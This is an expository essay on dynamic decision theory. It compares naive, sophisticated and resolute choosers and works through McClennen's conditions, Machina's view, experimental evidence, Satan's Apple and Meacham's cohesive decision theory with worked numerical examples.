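# Resolute choice and cohesive decision theory: keeping to a plan versus maximising expected utility from a prior

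## Plans, later choices and the ways they come apart

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. Much of it concerns a single choice at a single moment, but many things people want, such as savings or a finished course of treatment, come only from a series of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice in it looks well suited to them.

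Some philosophers respond that an agent should evaluate whole plans and then act on the best one, even if another remaining option later looks better. Edward McClennen called this "resolute choice" and set it out in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. Two later views, Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, also require the agent to act on a plan, specifically the one with the highest expected utility according to her initial probabilities.

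### Trees, plans and probabilities

Theorists draw a problem with several steps as a decision tree. Lotito lists the tree's standard parts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. The agent picks a branch at each choice point, an event outside her control determines which branch is followed at each chance point, and every path ends in an outcome.

Suppose a woman is considering buying a used car that she thinks is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Tomorrow a mechanic will test it for free. A sound car has an 80% chance of passing the test, and a faulty one has a 20% chance. After hearing the result, she either buys the car or walks away. Her decision tree starts with a chance point (the test), and each result leads to a choice point. If she buys, there is another chance point, where she finds out whether the car is sound.

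A plan, also called a "policy" or "strategy", specifies what the agent will do at every choice point she might reach. The buyer has four plans, because there are two possible results and she has two options after each. She judges the plans ex ante if she does so from the start of the tree, before any chance event or choice.

She could also turn the whole tree into one choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, pictured a player who picks a complete set of instructions and asks an umpire to carry them out, as Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, recounts. A tree recast in this way is its normalised version, or normal form. The agent chooses a plan at the start, and after that she has nothing left to decide. For the car it looks like this, with the probability of each case at the head of its column:

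| Plan | Sound, passes (0.4) | Sound, fails (0.1) | Faulty, passes (0.1) | Faulty, fails (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy either way | 10 | 10 | −20 | −20 | −5 |
| Buy only if it passes | 10 | 0 | −20 | 0 | 2 |
| Buy only if it fails | 0 | 10 | 0 | −20 | −7 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers in the middle columns are utilities, which measure how much the agent values each outcome. They need not measure money or selfish satisfaction. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) treats them as the agent's own valuations but notes that they could measure value by some other standard. A plan's expected utility is the sum of the utilities in its row, each multiplied by the probability of that case. "Buy only if it passes" gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 2, the highest of the four.

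The probabilities in the table are the buyer's prior, meaning the probabilities she has before the evidence in question comes in. When she hears the result she has to revise them, and the standard rule for doing so is conditionalisation. If she becomes certain of some evidence E, her new probability for any claim H is her old probability for H given E:

P_new(H) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The car had a 0.5 chance of passing overall, so if it passes, her probability that it is sound rises to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Buying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, and walking away has 0, so she buys. If the car fails, her probability that it is sound drops to 0.2 and buying has an expected utility of −14, so she walks away. Both choices match her best plan.

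The best plan agrees with the best later choices because the value of a plan, judged ex ante, is a weighted sum with one part for each test result (here 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2), and increasing any part increases the sum. So the best plan consists of the best choice after each result. The test was also worth waiting for, because without it her best option was to walk away with 0. I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, his theorem is that an agent who maximises expected utility and conditionalises will always seek free evidence that may bear on her decision.

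This buyer needs no willpower or theory of plans, but the example assumes that her tastes are the same at the garage as they were at home and that her plan doesn't affect what the mechanic finds. If either assumption fails, her later choice can differ from the one she planned.

### Hammond's potential addict

The economist Robert Strotz began the modern discussion in 1956 with a consumer who plans his spending over time. The consumer picks the plan he judges best at the outset but later departs from it, even though he correctly predicted his future desires and means. In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond reduced the problem to a decision tree with two choice points and no chance events.

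An agent can take an addictive drug or abstain. If she takes it, she later chooses whether to stop while the drug is still harmless or go on and become addicted. At the start, her first preference is to take the drug and then stop, her second is to abstain, and her last is to become addicted. Once she has started, however, she prefers going on to stopping. The outcome depends on how she handles this reversal, and Lotito works through the decision for three kinds of chooser.

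The naive chooser, whom Lotito calls "myopic", ignores the coming change in her preferences. Taking the drug and then stopping looks best, so she takes it. At the second choice point, continuing looks best, so she continues. She ends up addicted, the outcome she had ranked last, even though she did what she preferred at the time of each choice.

The sophisticated chooser reasons backwards from the end of the decision tree. She predicts that if she starts taking the drug she will not stop, so she rules out the plan "take the drug, then stop". She then chooses abstaining over addiction.

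The resolute chooser foresees the same change of preference but acts on her first evaluation. She takes the drug, reaches the second choice point, and stops because she planned to, although without the plan she would now choose to go on. Only she reaches the outcome that all three ranked highest at the start.

Taking the drug and then stopping is also the outcome of the normalised version. Hammond himself remarks that reasonable behaviour would have to lead to this outcome if the tree had only one decision node. Spreading the decisions over time therefore leaves the naive chooser much worse off, the sophisticated chooser somewhat worse off, and the resolute chooser no worse off.

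The usual name for what the naive chooser lacks is dynamic consistency: the plans acceptable at the start should agree with the continuations acceptable at each later point. The sophisticated chooser gets this agreement by cutting her plans down to what she will later want to do, and the resolute chooser by holding her later choices to the plan. (Hammond's papers need some care here. In *Rationality in Economics* he uses "dynamic consistency" for a different requirement, that an agent behave the same at a choice point whether one looks at the whole tree or treats the rest of it as a new problem. Even the naive addict passes that test, and the resolute one fails it.)

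A change of plan does not violate dynamic consistency if it comes from new information the agent had not allowed for. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, uses the Greek myth of Odysseus, whose route home passes the Sirens, singers who lure sailors to their deaths. Earlier sailors thought they were choosing between a short route and a long one. Their decision tree had no branch on which they heard the song and stayed to die, and keeping to a plan cannot correct that omission.

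Odysseus knew about the Sirens' song and escaped it by having his crew tie him to the mast. This is precommitment, which is easy to confuse with resolve. Precommitment adds an option at the start and removes the later choice, whereas the resolute addict still has the drug in front of her and could keep taking it. Meacham makes the same distinction between two senses of "binding" oneself. In the first, the agent has extra acts available, each of which leads directly to the outcome of some course of action. In the second, she has no extra acts, only the strength to do what she planned.

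In the critics' defence, I think the addict's tree supports resolute choice less than its good outcome suggests, because the agent's tastes change halfway through.

Hammond describes the case as having one agent at the first choice point and "an entirely different agent" at the second, which makes the tree a two-person game. This raises the question of why the second agent should defer to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, claiming that resolute choice differs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that a change of attitudes like Odysseus's does not meet. Defenders of resolute choice mostly have in mind an agent whose tastes stay fixed but who weighs risks in a way that expected utility theory forbids. The addict's case illustrates how the three choosers reason, but it is a poor test of which of them is right.

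### Newcomb's problem

The buyer also assumed that her plan did not influence the mechanic's findings. In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known problem in which a similar assumption fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, he designed it to make two standard principles of choice conflict.

An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a clear box containing $1,000. A nearly perfect predictor has already predicted her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted she would take both.

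| | Forecast: opaque box alone | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

To work out an expected utility here one needs a probability for each column, and it matters whether that probability may vary with the act. Meacham writes the expected utility of an act *a* as

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

where *w* runs over the ways the world might be, u(w) is the utility of each, and cr stands for the agent's credences, her degrees of belief. The colon is a placeholder, and evidential and causal decision theorists fill it differently.

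Evidential expected utility uses the agent's credence in *w* conditional on her performing *a*. It counts everything the act is evidence for, including things the act does not cause. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. Taking only the opaque box is then strong evidence that the million is inside, and its expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, and its expected utility is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes only the opaque box.

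Causal expected utility uses the agent's credence in *w* "imaged" on *a*. Roughly, for each way the world might be, she asks what would happen there if she did *a*, and moves her credence to that. Her choice cannot alter a box that the predictor has already filled. If her credence that the million is there is *p*, taking the opaque box alone is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, which is 1,000 more whatever *p* is. Causal decision theorists accept that people who reason this way tend to leave with less money. Meacham reports their standard reply, that the predictor rewards irrationality. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject causal dominance, the principle usually used to argue for taking both boxes, and defend taking both on other grounds.

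Suppose instead that the agent chooses a plan a day earlier, before the predictor has made a forecast, and that the forecast will be based on whatever plan she adopts and will keep to. Adopting the plan to take only the opaque box now helps cause the million to be there, so causal expected utility also strongly favours that plan. The next day, once the boxes have been filled and closed, the same calculation favours taking both, although her tastes have not changed and nothing unexpected has happened. A sophisticated causal chooser foresees that she will take both, as does the predictor, so she gets $1,000. A resolute causal chooser who ranked the plans the day before takes only the opaque box and very probably gets the million. An evidential chooser faces no conflict in this version, because on both days she favours taking only the opaque box.

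In both this tree and the addict's, the agent does better by her own initial ranking if she keeps to her plan. But agents can rank plans in different ways. Suppose a second buyer of the used car ranks plans by their worst possible outcome. She puts "never buy" at the top, because every other plan risks −20, and when the car passes its test she keeps to her plan and walks away. The requirement to keep to one's plan gives no reason to criticise her, since she is as steadfast as the first buyer, but a theory that requires her to maximise expected utility from her prior does. This raises the question of whether rationality over time requires only that an agent keep to the plan she ranks highest, or also determines how she must rank plans.

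## Resolute choice: McClennen's conditions and the case for them

McClennen took the more permissive view. A resolute chooser ranks her plans as she would if one choice at the start settled everything, and she acts on that ranking to the end of the decision tree, whether or not it follows expected utility. In *Connections* (online 2012), a late chapter of his book, he presents resolute choice as the solution to "a very specific problem", the dynamic inconsistency that people risk if they depart from expected utility theory when choosing in steps.

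### Allais's two choices as a tree

The most familiar example of such a person comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who posed two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. People most often take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

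No assignment of utilities fits that pattern. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers the certain million must have

u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.89 u($1M) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($1M) from both sides and adding 0.89 u($0) gives

0.11 u($1M) + 0.89 u($0) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.90 u($0),

so she should also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million to the 10% chance of $5 million. The usual pattern breaks the independence axiom, which requires that if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same.

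Howard Raiffa spread the problem over time in 1968, and Lotito retells his version. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 9:00 the agent draws a ball. If it is orange, she gets a fixed prize Q. If it is white, she chooses at 9:05 between A, which is $1 million for sure, and B, a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8:55 someone asks her which she will take if the ball is white. Her answer is a plan, and the two possible plans have these overall chances:

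| Prize for an orange ball | Plan to take A | Plan to take B |
|---|---|---|
| Q = $1M | $1M for certain | 10% chance of $5M, 89% of $1M, 1% of nothing |
| Q = $0 | 11% chance of $1M | 10% chance of $5M |

The rows are Allais's two choices. An agent with the common preferences therefore plans to take A if Q is $1 million and B if Q is nothing. But once she is holding a white ball she can no longer win Q, and she has the same two options whatever Q was.

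### Three ways to judge what is left

Suppose Q is nothing, the ball is white, and she would take the sure million if offered A or B with no urn involved. McClennen distinguishes three ways in which she could now judge her options. Let S be the set of plans at the start, D(S) the set of plans she finds acceptable then, and n the choice point she has reached.

She could judge A and B as continuations of plans, and ask which of them continues a plan she found acceptable at 8:55. McClennen writes the set of such continuations as D(S)(n), and here it contains only B.

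She could judge them de novo, as if the choice between A and B had no history. The result is D(S(n)ᵈ), which here contains only A.

Or she could judge them from n as truncated plans, meaning the options still open at n in a tree with a history. The ones she finds acceptable form the set D(S(n)), and she chooses from this set. For naive and sophisticated choosers, it contains whatever they would accept de novo, while for resolute choosers it contains the continuations of the plans they accepted at the start.

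### The four conditions

McClennen states his conditions on rational choice over time in terms of these sets, and Lotito gives them formally.

Simple reduction (SR) covers trees in which the agent makes just one choice, at the start. Every plan s has a prospect gₛ, the list of its possible outcomes with their probabilities. Under SR, s is in D(S) if and only if gₛ is among the acceptable prospects. Two plans with the same chances of the same outcomes are then equally good, however many stages the gambles have.

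Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence (NEC) requires that the same plans be acceptable whether the agent carries them out step by step or settles them with a single choice at the start. If sᴺ is the normalised, single-choice version of plan s, and Sᴺ is the set of all such versions, then s is in D(S) if and only if sᴺ is in D(Sᴺ). Together, SR and NEC amount to a condition McClennen calls plan reduction, under which an agent ranks the plans in any tree by their prospects alone.

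Dynamic consistency (DC) has two halves:

- Inclusion: if the agent can still carry out some plan in D(S) at n, then any continuation in D(S(n)) is also in D(S)(n).
- Exclusion: if the continuation of s at n is not in D(S(n)), then s is not in D(S).

Inclusion rules out later choosing something she never planned, and exclusion rules out planning on something she will later reject. Together they make D(S)(n) and D(S(n)) the same set wherever D(S)(n) is not empty. If she has departed from every acceptable plan, DC does not constrain what she does next.

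Separability (SEP) requires her to choose at n as she would if the decision problem began there, de novo. A continuation is in D(S(n)) if and only if the matching plan is in D(S(n)ᵈ). What she might have won, or might have chosen earlier, makes no difference.

Each condition looks reasonable alone, but someone with Allais's preferences cannot meet all four. SR and NEC require her to rank plans by their prospects, so she plans to take A when Q is $1 million and B when Q is nothing. DC then requires her to take A after a white ball in the first tree and B after a white ball in the second. But SEP requires the same choice in both trees, because the de novo problem is the same. McClennen drew the conditions from Hammond's argument that an agent who meets all of them must satisfy the ordering and independence axioms of expected utility theory.

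The three choosers differ in which condition they give up:

| Chooser | SR | NEC | DC | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | keeps | keeps | drops | keeps |
| Sophisticated | keeps | drops | keeps | keeps |
| Resolute | keeps | keeps | keeps | drops |
| Expected utility maximiser | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |

When Q is $0, the naive chooser announces B at 8:55 but takes A at 9:05. The sophisticated chooser foresees that she will take A, so she announces A, although she would have picked B if her announcement had been binding. The resolute chooser announces B and takes it. When Q is $1 million, all three announce A and take it. If the agent would instead take the gamble when choosing de novo, the three differ in the tree where Q is $1 million, not the one where Q is $0. The naive chooser then announces A but takes B, the sophisticated chooser announces B, and the resolute chooser announces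 A and takes it.

Other authors use the same labels for different conditions. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, counts an agent as dynamically consistent only if her choices in the tree match her choices in its static version. Sophisticated choosers can fail that test, but on McClennen's definitions they are dynamically consistent and violate NEC instead.

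### Machina on risk already borne

The economist Mark Machina reached nearly the same conclusion in 1989 by asking what the agent's preferences are after the draw. The usual argument assumes that she drops the finished part of the tree and applies her original preferences to what remains. Machina calls this assumption "consequentialism", and it plays the same role in the argument as SEP. He thinks an agent whose preferences violate independence has no reason to accept it. She ran an 89% risk of drawing an orange ball, and although he describes that risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", he thinks it can still be relevant to her preferences.

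Let V be the function that represented her preferences over whole gambles at 8:55. At 9:05, with Q at nothing, Machina has her compare

V($0, 0.89; A, 0.11) with V($0, 0.89; B, 0.11).

The 0.89 stays in the formula even though she now knows that the ball was white, so she is comparing the same prospects as at 8:55. She ranks them as she did then and takes B. A naive chooser would compare V(A) with V(B) and take A. Lotito treats Machina's agent and the resolute chooser as the same kind of agent, formalised in different ways.

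Machina's best-known illustration, retold by Etchart-Vincent, is of a mother with one gift and two children. She doesn't mind whether Abigail or Benjamin gets the gift, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the gift outright. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

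Her refusal is sensible, and it depends on a coin toss that is over. But a defender of SEP can describe the outcomes in more detail. Giving Abigail the gift after a fair toss is arguably a different outcome from giving it to her without one, and if the mother values them differently, her choice depends only on the outcomes still available to her. The urn case is harder for Machina because, while fairness explains why the toss still matters to the mother, it is less clear why 89 orange balls should still matter to someone holding a white one.

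### The pragmatic case

McClennen's main argument for giving up SEP is that people who keep it do worse by their own standards. In the urn problem, the naive and sophisticated choosers both end up with the 11% chance of $1 million, so he uses a decision tree with an extra option to distinguish them. The figures come from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

The agent prefers $2,400 for sure to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but she prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. At the start she can go up or down. If she goes up, she has a 34% chance of reaching a second choice, between $2,400 for sure and a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise gets nothing. If she goes down, she has a 34% chance of $2,401 and a 66% chance of $1. That is slightly better than a 34% chance of $2,400, but she still ranks it below a 33% chance of $2,500.

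The naive chooser goes up, intending to gamble, but takes the $2,400 if she gets the chance. Overall, she has a 34% chance of $2,400 and otherwise gets nothing. Going down would have given her the same odds, with a dollar more in either case. The sophisticated chooser knows she would not gamble, so she goes down. The resolute chooser goes up and gambles, and only she gets the prospect that all three ranked first.

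The sophisticated chooser can reply that she did as well as she could, since she would not have carried out the best plan. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sets out the resolute chooser's answer that the sophisticated chooser could have carried out that plan if she had not insisted on judging each choice as though she faced it for the first time.

Sophistication can also cost the chooser money in the urn problem. When Q is nothing, the sophisticated chooser would rather give a binding answer at 8:55 than wait and choose after seeing the ball, because it gets her the 10% chance of $5 million, which she prefers. She would even pay a little to be bound, and so to avoid choosing with free information. By Good's theorem, an expected utility maximiser who conditionalises never has reason to do this. Machina had already noted that sophisticated choosers can be averse to free information.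 The resolute chooser gets the same prospect without paying to be bound.

The sophisticated chooser can do worse still. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, describes an agent who knows nothing about the probabilities and scores each option by adding its best and worst outcomes. His example works with payoffs like these, where E and F are events outside her control:

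| Plan | E and F | E, not F | Not E | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 75 | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Go in, then play safe | 60 | 50 | 10 | 70 |
| Go in, then play bold | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 |

If she goes in and E happens, she chooses between safe and bold before learning about F. Her best plan at the start is to go in and play bold. But by the time she chooses, the 10 for "not E" is no longer possible, and safe scores 60 + 50 = 110 while bold scores 80 + 20 = 100. The sophisticated chooser foresees that she would play safe, so she compares 70 for going in with 80 for staying out, and stays out. Whatever happens, she gets 5 less than she would have got by going in and playing bold. Jaffray treats avoiding such strictly dominated choices as an undisputed requirement of rationality.

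Resolve also benefits the agent here from the later standpoint. Once E has happened, she prefers safe to bold, but bold still scores 100, whereas staying out would have left her with a gamble scoring 75 + 15 = 90. If E does not happen, she has 10 instead of 5. McClennen needs this pattern to defend resolve as cooperation between an agent's earlier and later selves. In a passage that Etchart-Vincent quotes, he requires that "both the ex ante self and the ex post self" can reasonably expect to benefit. Adrian Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, likewise describes McClennen's justification as twofold, since it has to hold both at the time of planning and at the time of choice.

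The urn case doesn't fit the pattern. When Q is nothing and the ball is white, the sophisticated chooser has $1 million for sure, which the agent, judging de novo, prefers to the resolute chooser's gamble. When the ball is orange, both have nothing. By the de novo ranking, resolve leaves her worse off if the ball is white and no better off if it is orange. Only the ranking she made at 8:55 favours resolve. McClennen could answer that his condition concerns the policy of being resolute, which may benefit her over many problems even if it leaves her worse off in this one. But for the urn case taken alone, the appeal to mutual benefit fails unless her preferences after the draw are the ones Machina describes.

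Verbeek objects to the whole style of argument, which McClennen calls "pragmatic foundationalism", the doctrine that success is both necessary and sufficient to show that a way of choosing is rational. Verbeek takes up a reply by David Velleman: picking a method of choice because it succeeds is itself a choice, and one needs a method for making it. This reasoning can be circular. In the urn example, someone who picks resolute choice because it does best by the 8:55 ranking has already used that ranking to decide. Verbeek concludes only that success cannot settle the matter alone, and he thinks each of the three ways of choosing can be the rational one in some circumstances. That seems fair for the urn, but it is less persuasive against Jaffray's example, where the sophisticated chooser loses 5 whatever happens.

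### Resolve as will and resolve as preference

Two people could announce B at 8:55 and take it at 9:05 for different reasons. One would by then prefer the sure million but takes the gamble because she resolved to. The other wants the gamble once the ball is drawn. They make the same choices at the urn, and both violate SEP. Etchart-Vincent associates the first kind of resoluteness with McClennen, who writes of an agent acting on her resolve when the plan calls for something she would rather not do, and the second with Machina, whose agent needs no willpower.

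Machina's agent acts on her present preference, so there is no need to explain why she doesn't give in to temptation. But her preference needs defending, in particular its dependence on a prize she can no longer win. The agent who relies on will, by contrast, has an ordinary preference for the sure million and needs a reason to act against it.

She also has to be able to do so, and Etchart-Vincent reviews doubts about whether she can. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person wins a prize for intending to drink something that will make her ill, whether or not she later drinks it. Once she has the prize, she has no reason to drink, and if she can foresee this, it is hard to see how she could form the intention. Jon Elster was pessimistic because people fail to bring about some states of mind, such as sleep or spontaneity, when they try to do so directly, and resolve may be one of them. George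 Ainslie, by contrast, argued that people keep resolutions by treating each temptation as a test case. A dieter who makes one exception has reason to expect more, so eating one cake puts her whole diet at risk. This gives her a present reason to stick to her plan, but it works best for temptations that recur, and the urn example involves only a single draw.

Resolve may also come in degrees. Jaffray proposes a procedure for an agent who will depart from her locally best option only if she loses no more than a set limit by doing so. She first removes all dominated plans. Then, working back from the end of the tree, she removes any plan that would make her lose more than the limit at some choice point, and picks her favourite from the rest. In the table above, she loses 10 by playing bold at the later choice. If she can tolerate that loss, she goes in and plays bold. If she can't, the only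 plan left is to go in and play safe. She scored that plan lowest of the three at the start, but it is at least not dominated.

### Which chooser people resemble

In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007; journal version 2009) investigated experimentally which of the three types of chooser real people resemble. Fifty students at the University of York worked through twelve decision trees, in three sets of four, with prizes of up to £150. All the trees were built on preferences like those in McClennen's $2,400 example. In one pair of options, students could take £30 for sure or an 80% chance of £50. In some trees they chose between these only after surviving a preliminary draw, and in others they made the whole decision at the start.

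Hey and Lotito recorded what each student chose and how much she would pay to play each tree. The students bid in groups of five. The highest bidder for one randomly chosen tree paid the second-highest bid to play it and kept whatever it paid out. Everyone received £20 for taking part.

The bids matter because we can't always tell the types apart from their choices alone. In a tree with a preliminary draw and one choice after it, naive and sophisticated choosers both take the option they prefer once the draw is over. But the naive chooser bids as if she will follow her original plan, while the sophisticated one bids according to what she expects to do. A resolute chooser bids like the naive one, but then follows the plan.

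Hey and Lotito note that when researchers ask people such a question twice, the answers differ roughly 25–35% of the time, so they didn't classify anyone on a single choice. They used all 24 observations for each student, twelve choices and twelve bids, to fit a naive, a resolute and a sophisticated model, and picked the one that made her answers most likely. Each model allowed for random error and for preferences that depart from expected utility. Most students came out as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few as sophisticated. Different assumptions about the form of the students' preferences would have changed the label of only two of the fifty.

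Many people do seem to choose as resolute choosers would, which counts against the suspicion that hardly anyone can. But the three models differ only for people who depart from expected utility theory, so the label means little for a student close to it. Etchart-Vincent, writing before this experiment, read the few earlier ones as showing that people mostly satisfy something like SEP and regularly violate dynamic consistency in her sense. She took this to mean that people tend to be naive or sophisticated rather than resolute. The experiment also cannot separate will from preference. In Hey and Lotito's resolute model, the student compares the prospects of whole plans at every choice point, which describes Machina's agent as well as it describes someone who keeps to a plan by willpower.

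## Cohesive decision theory: Meacham's rule and the case for it

McClennen lets an agent rank plans in many ways, provided she keeps to her ranking. Cohesive decision theory also requires her to rank them by expected utility, using the credences she started with. Meacham proposed it while criticising a defence of ordinary decision theory. Much of his case rests on problems in which ordinary decision theory leads people, through individually sensible choices, to bad results they could foresee.

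### Satan's Apple

The defence comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003). They imagine Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many pieces and offering them to Eve one at a time. She may take any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to her, the next is a quarter and worth 1/4, and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. Leaving the Garden is worth −10 to her. Satan halves the gap between offers each time, so he makes them all in two minutes.

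Suppose Eve is sure that her decision about one piece has no bearing on her decisions about the others. If she will take only finitely many other pieces, she stays in the Garden whether or not she takes the first. If she will take infinitely many others, she has to leave either way. Taking the first piece gains her 1/2 in both cases, so she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, and both causal and evidential decision theory endorse it. Eve therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, nine units less than if she had refused every piece.

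She could have done much better by taking the first *n* pieces and then stopping, which is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or about 0.999 for ten pieces. The value of this plan rises towards 1 as *n* grows, but taking every piece is worth −9. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes this drop at infinity as a general pattern and adds that agents like Eve are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to them but together leave them worse off.

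Arntzenius and colleagues think Satan's reasoning fails if Eve has to choose her whole set of pieces at once. They argue that with infinitely many options, rationality does not require her to take each piece just because taking it beats refusing it. But if she decides piece by piece, and no decision influences the next, they accept that rationality requires her to take every piece. Resolving to stop after a million would not help, because she would then have good reason to take one more.

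To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne replace Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding for her whether to take one particular piece. No advisor can affect the others, so each does best for Eve by taking his piece. An evidential decision theorist could disagree if the advisors think alike, since refusing a piece would then be evidence that the others refuse theirs. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne are causal decision theorists and reject this reasoning. They conclude that Eve is perfectly rational and that her trouble comes from being unable to bind herself.

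### The Binding Principle

Meacham turns this defence into a general claim, the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. The defence's authors confirmed this claim to him in correspondence.

The principle needs a restriction because, as Elga pointed out, it would otherwise excuse a rule that requires people to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they can't. Meacham suggests applying it only to rules of the "standard form", whose advice depends only on the agent's current credences, her current utilities and the acts available to her.

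Binding here has to mean having extra acts available, since extra willpower cannot help Eve while she follows standard decision theory.

To define the extra acts, Meacham first defines a decision problem as an agent's credences, utilities and available acts at a given time. A comprehensive strategy is a function that maps every decision problem to one of its available acts. It covers every decision an agent might face, whereas a plan for the used car covers only one decision tree. Each comprehensive strategy has a binding act, which leads directly to the outcome that following the strategy would have produced. With binding acts available, Eve could commit herself to taking exactly the first thousand pieces and remain in the Garden.

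Meacham rejects the Binding Principle by comparing it with a similar defence of causal decision theory. That defence concerns Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man must go to either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow. Death, a very reliable predictor, chose a city weeks ago, and he will die if he goes to the city she chose. If he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death is there, so he expects to do better in Damascus. If he then switches to Damascus, the same reasoning favours Aleppo.

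In a variant by Reed Richter, the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, and chooses his direction one step at a time. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside then. If he follows causal decision theory, he turns back whenever he becomes more confident about where he is heading. He spends four unpleasant hours walking back and forth before the threat of the jackals makes him settle on the nearer city.

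Some defenders of causal decision theory appeal to mixed acts, in which an agent lets a chance device decide for her. If the man tosses a coin to choose a city and Death cannot predict the toss, he has a 50% chance of surviving. These defenders could then say that a bad result doesn't matter if it arises only for agents without mixed acts. Meacham replies that a man with such a coin faces a different problem, with more options and a less capable Death. The coin would help him, but so would omniscience, and we don't excuse a theory's bad advice to ordinary people because an omniscient person would escape the consequences.

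Likewise, he thinks that saying Eve would be fine if she could bind herself amounts to saying that she would be fine in some other situation. The weaker claim that a decision rule isn't at fault for a bad result that no rule could avoid without binding does seem right to him. But this excuses standard decision theory only if every rule leads Eve to disaster, and Meacham offers cohesive decision theory as one that doesn't.

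A causal decision theorist could give up the Binding Principle and keep her theory. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees with Meacham about binding but remarks that someone who cares only about what each act causes has no puzzle to solve. The causal decision theorist should grant that agents like Eve end in disaster. Meacham's argument rules out one excuse for that result, but it doesn't show that the result is intolerable.

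### The cohesive rule

Cohesive decision theory tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do at the start, had she been able to. The "cohesive expected utility" of a comprehensive strategy is

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

Here CS is the proposition that the agent will act in accordance with the strategy, and each wᵢ is a way the world might be. ic gives her initial credences, and iu(wᵢ) is the utility she initially gave to wᵢ. As in the ordinary formula, the colon stands for conditioning in the evidential version and imaging in the causal version, here applied to her initial credences on CS. She should perform the act that a strategy with the highest CoEU selects for the problem she is in.

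Under the rule, both buyers in the used-car example should buy if the car passes its test, even the cautious one, who was allowed to walk away under resolute choice. Both still use the test result, because a strategy's input includes the agent's current credences. What she has learned therefore affects which act the strategy selects, but not which strategy is best.

Eve's case is harder because none of her strategies is best. Meacham therefore lets an agent follow any strategy that comes within some tiny margin of the upper limit, which for Eve is 1. With a margin of 1/1000, she may stop after ten pieces, or after eleven or twelve. Meacham claims only that the rule permits her to stop. It does not require her to stop at any particular piece, so at piece eleven she can switch to a strategy that takes eleven, at piece twelve to one that takes twelve, and if she keeps switching she ends up outside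 the Garden. The cohesive rule does not forbid this disaster, whereas Arntzenius and colleagues held that rationality requires it.

Initial credences and utilities are not part of the standard form, so a critic might complain that Meacham has compared two different kinds of rule. He answers with a version that uses only the agent's current attitudes:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

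Each icᵢ is a set of credences she might have started with, cr(icᵢ) is her current credence that she did start with it, and u is her current utility function. The inner sum gives a strategy's expected utility according to one candidate set, and the outer sum averages over the candidates, weighted by cr(icᵢ). Suppose the car buyer can't remember whether she first thought the car 50% or 30% likely to be sound, and gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. "Buy only if it passes" has an expected utility of 2 if she started at 50%, and 0.24 × 10 + 0.14 × (−20) = −0.4 if she started at 30%. The average is 0.8, so the strategy is still better than never buying, which has an expected utility of 0.

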